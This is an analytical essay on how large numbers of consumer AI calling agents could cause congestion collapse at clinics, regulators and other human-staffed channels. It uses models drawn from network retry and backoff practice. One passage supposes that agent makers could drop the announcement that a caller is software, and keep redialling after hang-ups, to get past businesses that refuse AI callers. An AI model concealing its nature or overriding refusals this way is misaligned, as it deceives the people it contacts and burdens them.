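# Preventing congestion collapse when many user-loyal AI agents compete for human attention

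## Loyal agents, human attention and congestion collapse

Congestion collapse occurs when a communication channel is so overloaded that more requests lead to less useful work. John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, introduced the term in 1984 for computer networks whose links fill with repeated copies of the same data. The Internet suffered the first of several such collapses in October 1986. A telephone line, inbox or booking system that relies on people to respond can fail in a similar way. This became a practical concern in the autumn of 2026, when Meta and Google released AI agents that phone businesses on a customer's behalf.

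An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A shared channel is an inbox, call queue or booking system that many people use to reach the same limited human time or places. The channel owner is the business, public body or person who receives the requests. A channel's offered load is all the requests that reach it in a given period, including repeats. Its useful throughput is the number of distinct matters it settles in that period. The problem is that an agent can add to the offered load with very little effort and without increasing useful throughput.

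### Agents for users and agents for platforms

A user-loyal agent pursues the interests of one user, not those of the platform or the person it contacts. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call much the same thing an "agent advocate" and contrast it with a "platform agent", which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own business. They compare a lawyer, who represents one party and should advance that party's interests, with a large online marketplace, which mediates between buyers and sellers, takes value from both, and decides how the two sides can interact. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to take over the marketplace's role, since the companies that run today's platforms already have the users, the data and the money.

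LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a similar distinction from research at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform that hosts the transaction, like the rented shoes at a bowling alley. It is convenient and works well on that platform, but it may never show the customer a competitor's product. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who sets it up and takes it from one marketplace to another.

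The case for agents that serve the user rests mostly on the risks of agents that serve a company. An agent that handles someone's mail, shopping and appointments learns far more about that person than a search engine does, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that a company with its own interests could use this knowledge to steer purchases much more precisely than advertising can. Switching would also be hard, because a rival agent would lack years of memory about the user. An agent advocate, which serves the user, could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, watch for attempts to track the user, and deal directly with whoever represents the other side. To make such agents possible, Kapoor and colleagues argue for public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, for open technical standards, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting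 competitors out.

A company that runs everybody's agents can limit congestion by telling them all to slow down. Kapoor and colleagues count that sort of control, the power to monitor what users do and pre-empt what the platform dislikes, among the harms of platform agents. Anyone who accepts their case gives up the simplest way to limit congestion and has to find another.

### What consumer agents could do by late 2026

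Since 12 November 2026, Meta's consumer agent, Muse, has been able to phone businesses in the United States, schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*. Only paying subscribers get the feature. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, gives the entry price as $20 a month, with a $100 tier for heavier use, and lists restaurants, insurers and cable companies among the businesses Muse can ring. Muse has more than 10 million users in all, according to Сизов (2026), in *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. In the same article, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, suggests using the feature to call the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences. The feature's targets therefore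 include public offices that already have queues, as well as businesses that want customers.

People made some of the early calls. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that in September Meta tested a version in which call-centre workers did the talking.

Google's equivalent, Call for Me, runs on its Gemini models. It began on 24 September 2026 as an early preview for paying US subscribers with a Pixel 11 phone, and Keverenge dates its arrival on the older Pixel 10 to November. Gemini works through the phone menu, waits on hold, and tells whoever answers that it is an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives examples such as asking whether a hardware store has an item in stock, or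 rescheduling an appointment. Gemini cannot share health information or complete a payment by phone, according to Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*, so a patient who uses it to call a doctor's office would have to take over for part of the conversation. Besides making calls, Gemini can book reservations and order groceries through apps that Google has approved. Leong (2026), in *Google Pixel Drop Gives Gemini New Superpowers To Run Your Errands*, reports that this range widened in November.

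OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. They matter more for inboxes and calendars than for phone lines. A user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot works in the background and reports back when it needs a decision (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among the tasks. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), advertises an agent that can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. Access is narrower than for Muse because OpenAI started with its Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, at one dot each, though it eventually wants teams of dots working together.

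Other companies' AI agents can also make phone calls. Keverenge notes that Grok Bot can call US businesses and individuals who have agreed to be called, that Anthropic's Claude can place calls through outside services such as AgentPhone, and that the start-up Instinct sells calling as part of a concierge service.

None of these products is an agent advocate in the full sense, since a company controls each one and most of the computing happens on that company's machines. The way these companies make money may also weaken the products' loyalty to users. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. That gives Meta a reason to favour errands that end in a purchase. But when Muse rings a clinic or a cable company, Meta does not host the transaction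 and has no obvious stake in how long other callers wait, so the receptionist is in effect dealing with an agent that works only for its user.

### What a free call costs

Suppose a clinic has one phone number and three receptionists. Calls last four minutes on average, so each receptionist can handle 15 an hour and the three together can handle 45. When all three are busy, one comes free about every 80 seconds.

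Suppose callers are already waiting on a Monday morning when one patient's agent joins the queue to ask whether an earlier appointment has opened up. The call takes four minutes of a receptionist's time and delays everyone behind it by 80 seconds. If 45 more people ring before the queue next empties, their extra waiting adds up to an hour (45 × 80 seconds = 3,600 seconds). The patient, meanwhile, is doing something else. Economists call this kind of delay an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

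Human callers impose the same burden on each other, but they also spend their own time on the call. Someone who expects twenty minutes of hold music will skip the call unless it matters, and that reluctance keeps the queue shorter. It is a crude form of rationing that favours people with free mornings over people on shift. An agent that holds the line for a warehouse worker does that worker a real service, but it also removes the reluctance to call.

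The subscription prices do little to replace it. A $20-a-month Muse plan includes 500 million tokens a week, the units of text that a model processes, but Owen (2026) points out in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* that it is unclear how calls count against that allowance. Within the allowance, an extra call adds nothing to the user's bill. If Meta had kept call-centre staff making the calls, it would have paid wages for every call, and somebody there would have watched the volume.

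When calls take less effort, people also have reason to make calls they would otherwise have skipped. LaMontagne lists finding a contractor, comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease as chores that people often avoid now but that become feasible once the legwork takes almost no effort, and adds that an agent can negotiate with several sellers at once. This has no downside for the user, but it interrupts more people. If a household that once called two plumbers has its agent call twelve, ten more plumbers stop work to answer the phone and don't get the job.

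The size of this extra load is hard to predict. *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026), a post by a British specialist in digital public services, warns that agents like Muse could "vastly increase demand" on telephone lines. It gives no figures, and suggests that those who run services probably have a few years before such agents become mainstream. That seems right for most lines, since ten million users are few compared with all telephone callers, and only paying users can have Muse place calls. The lines at risk are those where many people want the same thing at the same time, such as the line to a clinic that releases its appointments at eight in the morning.

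### Congestion, and the collapse of 1986

Congestion means that the offered load exceeds capacity, so some requests wait or get lost. If 60 patients ring the clinic in an hour, each about a different matter, and the receptionists can settle only 45, the other 15 patients wait or give up, but the clinic is still settling as many matters as it can. Under congestion collapse, useful throughput falls as the load rises, because repeated requests and wasted work take up capacity. The receptionists are just as busy but settle only 30 matters, or 20.

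Computer networks showed how a system can get from the first condition to the second without anybody attacking it. Nagle described the mechanism in January 1984 in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, or RFC 896, one of the technical notes (Requests for Comments) that document how the Internet works. His employer's private network joined sites in Michigan, California and England over links of very different speeds, which made it a good place to see the problem early.

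The Internet carries data in small packets. When packets reach a junction faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the junction stores them in a queue. The receiving computer confirms each delivery with an acknowledgement. If the sending computer, or host, receives no acknowledgement before its timer runs out, it treats the packet as lost and sends another copy. This works well on a lightly loaded network.

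As load rises, queues lengthen and packets take longer to arrive. Up to a point this is harmless, because each packet still exists in only one copy. But a sudden burst of traffic can increase the delay faster than hosts update their estimates of round-trip time. Their timers then expire for packets that are still waiting in a queue, and the hosts send those packets again. Both copies cross the same overloaded link, which lengthens the queue further and causes timers to expire at more hosts.

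Eventually the queues fill all the memory at the junctions, which then discard packets. Those packets really are lost, so the hosts are right to resend them, but this adds to the traffic. Each packet ends up crossing the network several times, and new data arrives at a small fraction of the normal rate. Nagle stressed that this condition is stable and can persist as long as the hosts keep sending. His group had deliberately pushed its own network into it to check. The ARPANET, the large research network of the time, had avoided it so far, which he attributed to its spare capacity.

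In October 1986 the network between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, two sites about 400 yards apart, ran out of spare capacity. The flow of data fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, according to Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). A typed page of 2,000 characters, which normally took half a second to cross, now took more than six and a half minutes. Jacobson solved the problem by changing how computers sent data, without changing the cables. He introduced a retry timer that followed delays more closely and a rule, later known as AIMD, for raising the sending rate slowly and cutting it sharply.

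The weak point was that hosts could not tell a lost packet from a late one, and a phone agent can make the same mistake. KallyAI, a small vendor of calling agents, already lists in its release notes a feature that automatically retries a call when the line is busy or nobody picks up. At the clinic, a redial that meets another busy tone is fairly harmless because it ties up no receptionist. Repeats do damage when they reach a person. Suppose an agent leaves a request for a callback at 8:05, hears nothing, rings again at 8:20 and gets through at 8:50. A receptionist books the appointment. At 9:30 a colleague works through the callback list and phones a patient who no longer needs anything. The first request was only late, but the agent treated it as lost, so the clinic handled one matter twice. If every matter reached the staff twice, at four minutes a time, three receptionists working without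 a break would settle only 22 or 23 matters an hour. The line would move more slowly for the patients still waiting, which would give their agents more reason to try again.

### Where people differ from packets

The comparison with network congestion is useful because in both cases delay leads to repeated messages, which cause more delay. It holds less well for the recipient, who here is a person.

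Nobody can expand human time quickly. Between 1986 and 1988 the US National Science Foundation made its backbone network about 27 times faster, raising its speed from 56,000 bits per second to about 1.5 million. The same increase at the clinic would mean hiring 78 more receptionists. Recruiting and training even one takes weeks, while an update to a popular agent can change the load overnight. The clinic could use its own AI to answer calls, which may help a great deal with simple questions. But that would not add any appointments to the doctors' day, and once calls are easy to answer, agents will compete for appointments in the booking system instead.

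Some requests also matter more than others. A router on the early Internet could drop whichever packet arrived when its memory was full, without knowing its contents, because the sender had a copy and would send it again. A clinic that turned callers away like this would sometimes lose one with chest pain and keep one asking about parking. Callers don't drop out of a long queue at random either. People give up when they are tired, ill or due at work, while an agent need not give up at all. In a mixed queue, places therefore tend to go to whoever has the more persistent software, regardless of how urgent the request is. Counting only the number of requests settled would not reveal this.

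A receptionist can also hang up, and many businesses already do this to AI callers, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Owen. Losing ten seconds is much better than losing four minutes, so the ability to refuse protects a human channel in a way that had no close counterpart in the network of 1986. Businesses have also gone to court to keep agents out. LaMontagne reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

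But refusal only works if the answerer can tell whether the caller is an agent. Call for Me uses the customer's own phone number, so the receptionist knows that the caller is software only because Gemini announces it. A clinic that hangs up on every agent that identifies itself puts those agents at a disadvantage and gives their makers a reason to drop the announcement. An agent that redials after every hang-up would also reduce the saving from refusal. The law may limit refusal too. Loosemore asks whether a British service could lawfully turn away a disabled person's agent, given that the Equality Act 2010 requires reasonable adjustments, and expects the answer to be messy.

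In 1986 the Internet also had the advantage that a large share of its hosts ran the same Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. A few engineers could repair the senders by changing one body of code, and most of the people who installed it worked at universities and laboratories that wanted the network to function. Consumer agents come from rival companies, each of which has promised its customers an assistant that gets things done. If Muse waits its turn while a competitor's agent keeps redialling, Meta's customers may notice only that the competitor's agent got the appointment.

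## Measuring whether a channel is close to collapse

To detect a collapse, the clinic has to know how many separate problems its callers bring and how many of those it resolves. It can't detect one from a log of answered calls, because the receptionists stay busy during a collapse.

### What to count

The unit to count is the distinct matter, such as one patient's wish for an earlier appointment, however many calls it takes. A patient who calls about a prescription and then about a blood test has raised two matters, while three calls from an agent about the same blood test count as one matter with two repeats. Linking calls by patient and subject is safer than linking them by phone number, because an agent may use the patient's own number one day and a calling service's number the next.

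A sample of calls is enough to estimate r, the average number of repeat calls per matter. Suppose the receptionists mark each of 200 calls as new or repeat. If a share p of them are repeats, r = p/(1 − p), so r is 1 if 100 calls are repeats and 3 if 150 are.

The receptionists should also time first calls and repeat calls separately, including any typing they do afterwards. A status call is usually shorter than a booking, but a receptionist still has to find the record and read it out. The phone system's count of attempted calls overstates the staff's workload because it includes redials that got a busy tone.

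Abandonment, the share of callers who hang up before anyone answers, becomes harder to interpret once agents join the queue. When 60 people an hour ring a clinic line that can serve 45, some hang up and the queue stops growing. If agents make the same calls and stay on the line, abandonment drops to zero while the queue grows by 15 calls an hour. A falling abandonment rate can therefore accompany longer waits. People who hang up may ring again later, so the clinic also needs to find out how many patients never got through.

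### Useful throughput as a formula

Let C be the staff minutes available in an hour, s the minutes a matter takes if nobody asks about it again, d the minutes each repeat takes, and r the average number of repeats per matter. Each matter then uses s + d·r staff minutes, so the staff can settle at most

C / (s + d·r)

matters an hour. When fewer matters than that arrive, the clinic settles them all and the repeats only use up slack. When more arrive, the formula gives its useful throughput.

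Three receptionists supply 180 minutes an hour. Suppose a matter takes four minutes and a repeat takes two.

| Repeats per matter (r) | Staff minutes per matter | Matters settled an hour | Calls answered an hour | Average call, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 45 | 45 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 60 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 14 | about 13 | about 77 | 2.3 |

As the clinic gets worse at its job, two familiar measures of call-centre performance improve. Between the first row and the last, the staff answer 70% more calls and the average call gets shorter, but they settle 70% fewer matters.

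Hiring more receptionists is an expensive solution. To settle 45 matters an hour at five repeats each, the clinic would need 630 staff minutes per hour, or ten and a half receptionists, compared with three if the repeats stopped.

Requests can also take longer to handle without becoming more frequent. If agents ask such detailed questions that each matter takes eight minutes instead of four, throughput falls to 22.5 an hour even with no repeats. A clinic that sees its throughput fall should therefore look at s as well as r.

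The formula overstates waste because it counts every repeat, even one that carries new information. If a patient calls back because the pain has spread, for example, the receptionist should log that call as a new matter.

### How waiting produces repeats

If r stayed constant, extra demand would cause congestion but not collapse. At two repeats per matter, the clinic would settle 22.5 matters an hour however many patients rang. Throughput falls as load rises only if r also rises, which it tends to do because people who wait longer ask for updates more often.

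Suppose the clinic keeps a list of open requests, and each patient's agent calls for an update every four opening hours until staff settle the request. A request that waits eight hours brings two status calls, and one that waits twenty hours brings five. With B requests open, the clinic gets B/4 status calls an hour, which take B/2 staff minutes. That leaves 180 − B/2 minutes for settling requests at four minutes each, so useful throughput is 45 − B/8 requests an hour.

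If 40 new matters arrive every hour, the clinic is below its capacity of 45. With 24 requests open, the staff settle 42 an hour and the list shrinks. With 40 open, they settle 40 an hour and the list stays the same length. Above 40, the list grows, and each added request slows the staff further. The tipping point is T(C − λs)/d open requests, where λ is the number of new matters an hour and T is the number of hours between status calls.

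One receptionist's absence for a four-hour morning is enough to push the clinic past this threshold. The other two start with an empty list and can settle at most 30 matters an hour while 40 arrive, so about 52 requests are open by the end of the morning. When the third receptionist returns, the team can settle only 38 or 39 matters an hour, so the list keeps growing. After three more eight-hour days, about 280 requests would be open and the clinic would be settling 10 matters an hour. The network between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley got stuck in much the same way in 1986.

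A real clinic would probably break the cycle sooner, because some patients would give up or go elsewhere, and a manager would notice the list and bring in help. Still, the example shows how strongly the limit on open requests depends on T. If patients checked only once every sixteen opening hours, or two working days, the clinic could have 160 open requests before the list grew out of control.

Kishan Chetan, who runs customer-service software at Salesforce, forecast in an October 2026 essay that personal agents will create more contact-centre traffic than they remove, because he expects them to check more often than people do. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic*, quotes his main example, in which a person might check on a delayed order once, while an agent told to watch it can call every few hours until it ships. This mechanism is sound, and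 it is the one at work in the clinic, but there is little evidence for the forecast. Rijo found no survey, call count or date in the essay, and its second half describes products that Salesforce sells to businesses for answering such calls. Chetan also concedes that most of what personal agents do so far needs no phone call. Whether they increase traffic overall depends on how many calls they make and how many they save by using a website instead, and Chetan estimates neither.

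### A simulated market where every customer has an agent

Besides making repeated status calls to one person, an agent can contact many people about the same matter, as the household's agent does when it rings twelve plumbers. Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated a market of this kind in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026).

In Krishnan and Imas's market, customers look for contractors. Each customer has six hidden weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about each of a contractor's attributes. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, fit a standard form with fields for price, availability and distance, but others, such as repairing a historic staircase, are hard to describe that way. Krishnan and Imas varied whether the platform learned the weights from a form or from free text, which a program interpreted using either fixed rules or a language model.

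They also varied how customers and contractors found each other. Under search, a customer messages contractors in ranked order until one fits. Under central matching, the platform draws up the shortlist. A match goes through only if it is good enough for both sides. To score a match, Krishnan and Imas multiplied each of the contractor's attributes by the customer's true weight for that attribute, added the results, and subtracted the cost of searching.

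In a small market, the language model produced better matches than the form, mostly because it could interpret untidy descriptions. Its ability to ask follow-up questions helped much less. Central matching did better than search when each message took enough attention, because it needed fewer messages.

Krishnan and Imas then gave agents to more customers. When every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare (roughly the value of the matches minus costs) fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss.

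The response rate fell further than crowding alone would produce. If contractors had kept sending 48 replies as requests rose from 100 to 500, the rate would have fallen to 9.6%. At 2%, they sent only 10 replies. Assuming both percentages start from the same baseline, total replies fell by almost four-fifths, which fits the definition of collapse.

This result may not carry over well to people, because the contractors are software and run short of computing power. A human plumber with hundreds of messages would soon change tactics, perhaps by answering only old customers or by charging for quotes. Krishnan and Imas also do not say in the essay how many customers, contractors or runs produced the figures, or how much the results varied. The simulation makes it plausible that helpful agents can ruin a market when everybody has one, but the 88% is not an estimate for any real trade.

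### Complaints to a US regulator

The best official figures on a surge come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about financial companies and forwards them to the company for an answer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
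| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting made up 88% of all complaints in 2025. About 5.1 million complaints that year concerned Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the credit bureaus whose files lenders use to judge borrowers.

The CFPB writes that the increases "coincide with" language models and AI agents, and it accuses bad actors of using them to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. But complaints had nearly tripled by 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The agency also points to credit-repair firms that file for their customers and social-media personalities who urge followers to complain. All of these may have contributed, and we can't tell how much each did from the totals alone.

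The CFPB's complaint system has not collapsed at intake. Of the complaints it forwarded to companies in 2025, the CFPB sent 97% within a day, and companies answered 99.6% on time. Intake is largely automatic, so it can absorb a doubling in volume that a reception desk could not.

The 99.6% timely rate doesn't reflect how long people wait, because companies have up to 60 days to give a final answer and an answer on day 55 still counts as timely. The response times show signs of congestion. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), TransUnion and Equifax had each taken about 40 days on average since 2022, and Experian had used nearly the full 60 since early 2023. By mid-2025, the average at all three bureaus exceeded 50 days. An answer also doesn't always settle the matter. The CFPB found near-identical replies that the bureaus had each used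 more than a thousand times.

These figures do not give a reliable value for r. The published totals already exclude duplicates that the CFPB identified. Companies returned another 302,200 complaints as duplicates in 2025, about 5% of what they received, which would put r at only 0.05. But a person can file separate complaints about up to four companies in one visit to the complaint form. Someone with the same error in three credit files may therefore be counted three times for what most people would call one problem, and no company would regard the complaint it received as a duplicate.

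The bureaus also disagree about who has complained before. About 90% of people in the relevant group say they had already disputed the item with the bureau. Equifax confirms this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian has reported earlier disputes at a higher rate than the complainants themselves in most months since 2024. Three companies in the same business that receive the same kind of complaint are unlikely to have customers who differ that much, so the gap probably comes from how each company matches new complaints to old disputes.

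Similar wording is not a safe way to identify repeat complaints. Two people with different errors in their credit files can download the same letter, and a language model can write the same complaint twice in different words. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the financial fraud blog Frank on Fraud, counts 43% of the complaint narratives published between March 2015 and July 2026 as copies of templates and treats them as bogus. That figure may be a fair measure of boilerplate, but it doesn't show how many complaints are repeats.

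Complaint figures for 2026 will be hard to compare with those for 2025. The National Consumer Law Center's press release *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) describes a notice, shown since 4 February, that tells people not to complain about a credit report unless they have first disputed it with the credit bureau. If fewer complaints arrive, the total will not show whether duplicates or genuine grievances have fallen. In June the CFPB also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days. It had a reason to do so, because the old definition included complaints only a few minutes old, but such a change can shorten the backlog without anyone resolving a complaint.

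### Courts, consultations and applications

Evidence from other public bodies is broader but less quantitative. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges in demand in 12 countries. They searched with language models, had human reviewers check the results, and kept 84 cases from 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI.

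Appeals are prominent among the more serious cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Claimants now contest refusals more often because doing so has become easy, though Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. Dutch councils have received more and longer objections to property valuations. In Britain, online money claims in the civil courts and consultations on local plans have both drawn more and longer submissions.

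Longer requests are a more common problem than more requests. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests became more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In the formula, AI has so far raised s at least as often as it has raised the number of requests. In 87% of cases, the cause was text that was easy to generate and that people then submitted by hand, so the surges mostly predate agents that can handle a whole procedure alone.

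These cases show that officials in many places believe they have a problem. They do not measure how common the problem is, because the collection leaves out any surge that nobody blamed on AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have volume figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim and describe the effects so far as moderate. Their case records have no field for repeats, so they cannot show whether any of these services is near collapse.

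Grant applications need a different unit of measurement. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London found that applications to a dozen research funders had risen 57% since 2022. Each application may be a distinct and honest proposal, but if the funders' budgets stay the same, reading more applications doesn't lead to more grants.

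An employer who spends 12 minutes on each of 100 applications takes 20 hours to fill one vacancy. With 600 applications, the employer must spend 120 hours or cut the reading time to two minutes each. Output measured in applications processed would appear to rise sixfold in either case, although the employer still fills only one vacancy. The employer should therefore track vacancies filled and the hours each one takes.

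Volunteers who maintain open-source software can receive duplicate reports even when each person sends only one. If five people point AI tools at the same code, all five may independently report the same security flaw. Suppose the flaw takes two hours to confirm and fix, and each further report takes half an hour to recognise as a duplicate. The four duplicates then double the work. In this case, r rises with the number of people examining the code, even if they all wait patiently for a reply.

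### Demand that tedious procedures used to suppress

A surge may also mean that a service is finally reaching the people it exists for. Some people who qualify for a benefit never claim it because the form is too difficult, and some leave errors in their credit files because they cannot face the correspondence. Schmitz and colleagues expect demand to rise as agents take over that work, and they cite a precedent from before language models. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because people began reporting potholes and other problems they had previously ignored.

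Some public budgets depend on people's reluctance to claim. The UK Department for Work and Pensions plans its benefit spending around past take-up, so a wave of valid claims could still strain its budget. A channel owner in that position has a motive to describe the new claimants as abusers, and outsiders should ask for the figures before they agree.

People who deal with CFPB complaints disagree about which kind of surge they are seeing. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, Joann Needleman, a financial regulation lawyer, says boilerplate and duplicates are burying the real disputes. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt-collection agency, expects extra identity checks to deter legitimate complaints while doing little about frivolous ones. Kaplan's view carries some weight because debt collectors are often the target of complaints.

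Outcomes give some idea of who is right. By the CFPB's count, the three credit bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, usually a change to the person's credit file, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That increase of several hundred thousand suggests that some of the additional complaints were neither duplicates nor inventions. But the total number of complaints of all kinds roughly doubled, so the share that ended in such relief from the three bureaus fell from about 41% to about 32%. The new complaints therefore seem to have succeeded less often than the old ones.

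Even this measure has weaknesses. The CFPB found that companies defined non-monetary relief differently. A bureau might also delete a disputed entry because checking it isn't worth the cost, and the CFPB says some businesses now dispute accurate entries to try to raise a customer's score. The surge probably includes many valid and many invalid complaints, but nobody has measured the proportions.

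A smaller channel can do better, because its staff can trace individual matters. Two clinics like the one above might both have phone logs that show a rise from 45 calls an hour to 90. At the first, the calls come from 90 patients with different problems. The staff still settle 45 problems an hour, and the clinic needs more capacity or a simpler way to handle routine requests. At the second, 45 patients are each calling twice about the same problem, and the staff settle only 30 an hour. More staff would help there too, but the clinic would gain more by giving patients less reason to ask again.

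The first clinic may not stay that way for long, because it leaves half its patients waiting and their agents will soon start asking for updates. After a day or two, its calls will include as many repeats as the second clinic's. A manager who first samples the calls at that point could easily blame impatient agents for a problem that began as a shortage of receptionists. To avoid that mistake, the clinic has to sample its calls regularly, starting before a surge, and record when each matter first arrived.

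## Choosing when an agent should try again

Most repeat requests reach the clinic because an agent sent a request and got no useful answer. The agent needs a rule for how long to wait before trying again and when to stop. Network engineers have worked on such rules since the early 1970s. Some apply to human channels almost unchanged, but others deal with a kind of failure that rarely occurs on phone lines.

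### What a sender can learn from a failure

A congestion signal is anything that tells a sender the channel is overloaded, and backoff means waiting longer or sending less after such a signal. Human channels have rough equivalents of the signals that computers use:

| On a network | On a human channel | What the sender still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, inferred from a missing acknowledgement | An email or voicemail that nobody answers | Whether the request is lost or only late |
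| Delay | A long hold, or slow replies | Whether the channel is overloaded or this request is hard |
| An ECN mark, which a router puts on a packet it still delivers | A recorded message that states the current wait | How long the overload will last |
| HTTP 429, a web server's "too many requests" | A busy tone | When to try again |
| HTTP 429 with a Retry-After time | "Please ring after two o'clock" | Whether the stated time is honest |

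Explicit congestion notification (ECN) delivers a warning along with the data, so the sender can slow down before anything is lost. A 429 arrives only after the server has refused a request. According to tianpan.co's engineering blog post *The Backpressure Signal Your Inference Provider Refuses to Send*, companies selling access to language models offer no earlier warning, so customers see normal service until the refusals start. Delay is a poor substitute for a warning because long answers also take longer to produce.

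Senders also can't see each other. *Contracts*, by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, points out that a sender can't tell whether it has one competitor or three if the competing traffic is the same in both cases. An agent that has been on hold at the clinic for 20 minutes can't tell whether there were fifteen ordinary calls ahead of it or five long ones. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022), in *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*, describe the same problem for users of an overloaded cloud server, who know only whether their own requests got through.

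An automatic reply lets an agent distinguish a lost request from one that is still waiting for an answer, which it cannot do from silence alone. If the reply reads "We have your message, reference 4417, and will answer by Thursday," the agent has no reason to send the request again. At most, it might need to check the status after Thursday.

The channel owner could abuse that trust. A clinic that wants fewer calls might announce a two-hour wait when the real wait is twenty minutes, and an obedient agent would go away. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011), the current Internet standard for retry timers, considers a similar attack, in which somebody delays packets to make a sender wait longer. Paxson and colleagues think the attacker would gain little, since anyone able to delay a packet can often discard it too.

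That reassurance is weaker for a clinic. An owner who leaves the phone ringing will get complaints, while one who overstates the wait can drive callers away without getting any. A single agent can't detect this, but a company that runs thousands of agents could compare the waits the clinic announces with how long callers who stayed on the line actually waited.

### A timer that follows the delay

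When the owner gives no time, the agent needs its own estimate of how long an answer should take. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, set out the method that repaired the Internet's timers after the 1986 collapse. The sender keeps a running average of the delay, *a*, and a running estimate of how far delays stray from that average, *v*. When an answer arrives after a delay *m*, the sender updates both:

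error = m − a

a ← a + error/8

v ← v + (|error| − v)/4

timeout = a + 4v

Dividing by eight stops one odd measurement from moving the average far. The variation has a larger weight, a quarter, so the timeout rises quickly when delays become erratic.

Suppose the clinic's email replies have taken 10 working hours on average, with a typical deviation of 6. The timeout is 10 + 4 × 6 = 34 hours. The next reply takes 26 hours, 16 more than average. This raises the average to 12 hours and the deviation to 8.5, so the timeout becomes 12 + 4 × 8.5 = 46 hours. If another clinic had a 10-hour average but a deviation of only 1 hour, an agent could reasonably ask again after 14 hours.

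The older specification suggested waiting twice the average, which would give 20 hours at both clinics. Jacobson and Karels calculated that this rule would work at loads of up to about 30% of capacity. Above that, delays vary so much that senders resend packets that are still on their way. Jacobson and Karels expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity.

A fixed timer causes the same problem at the clinic. Suppose callbacks normally come within two hours, and every agent repeats its request every four hours until it gets one. On a bad Monday callbacks take nine hours, so each agent repeats its request twice. With two repeats per matter, the receptionists can settle only half as many matters, which delays callbacks further.

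Two details in the standard also matter for human channels. A sender that has sent the same packet twice can't tell which copy an acknowledgement is for, so it must leave that delay out of its average unless a timestamp identifies the copy. An agent that has emailed twice has the same problem unless the reply quotes a reference number. The sender must also double its timeout each time the timer expires. It may wait longer than the standard's formulas require, but no less.

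The method works badly for an individual patient because it needs many measurements. A computer can time thousands of packets in a minute, but most people email their doctor a few times a year. After a single measurement, the standard sets the timeout at three times the measured delay. It would be better for the clinic to publish its reply times, or for the agent's maker to pool reply times across users.

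Before any round-trip time has been measured, the standard sets the timer to one second. Paxson and colleagues chose this value partly because more than 97.5% of the connections in a large study had round-trip times below it. They accepted some unnecessary repeats on the slowest connections in return for faster recovery on the others. A clinic could choose the first wait for agents in the same way. If it answers 97 of every 100 emails within three working days, three days is a sensible first wait.

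### ALOHA and the cost of collisions

A sender uses a timer to decide when to suspect a failure. If several senders failed because they all tried at once, they also need a way to avoid retrying at the same time.

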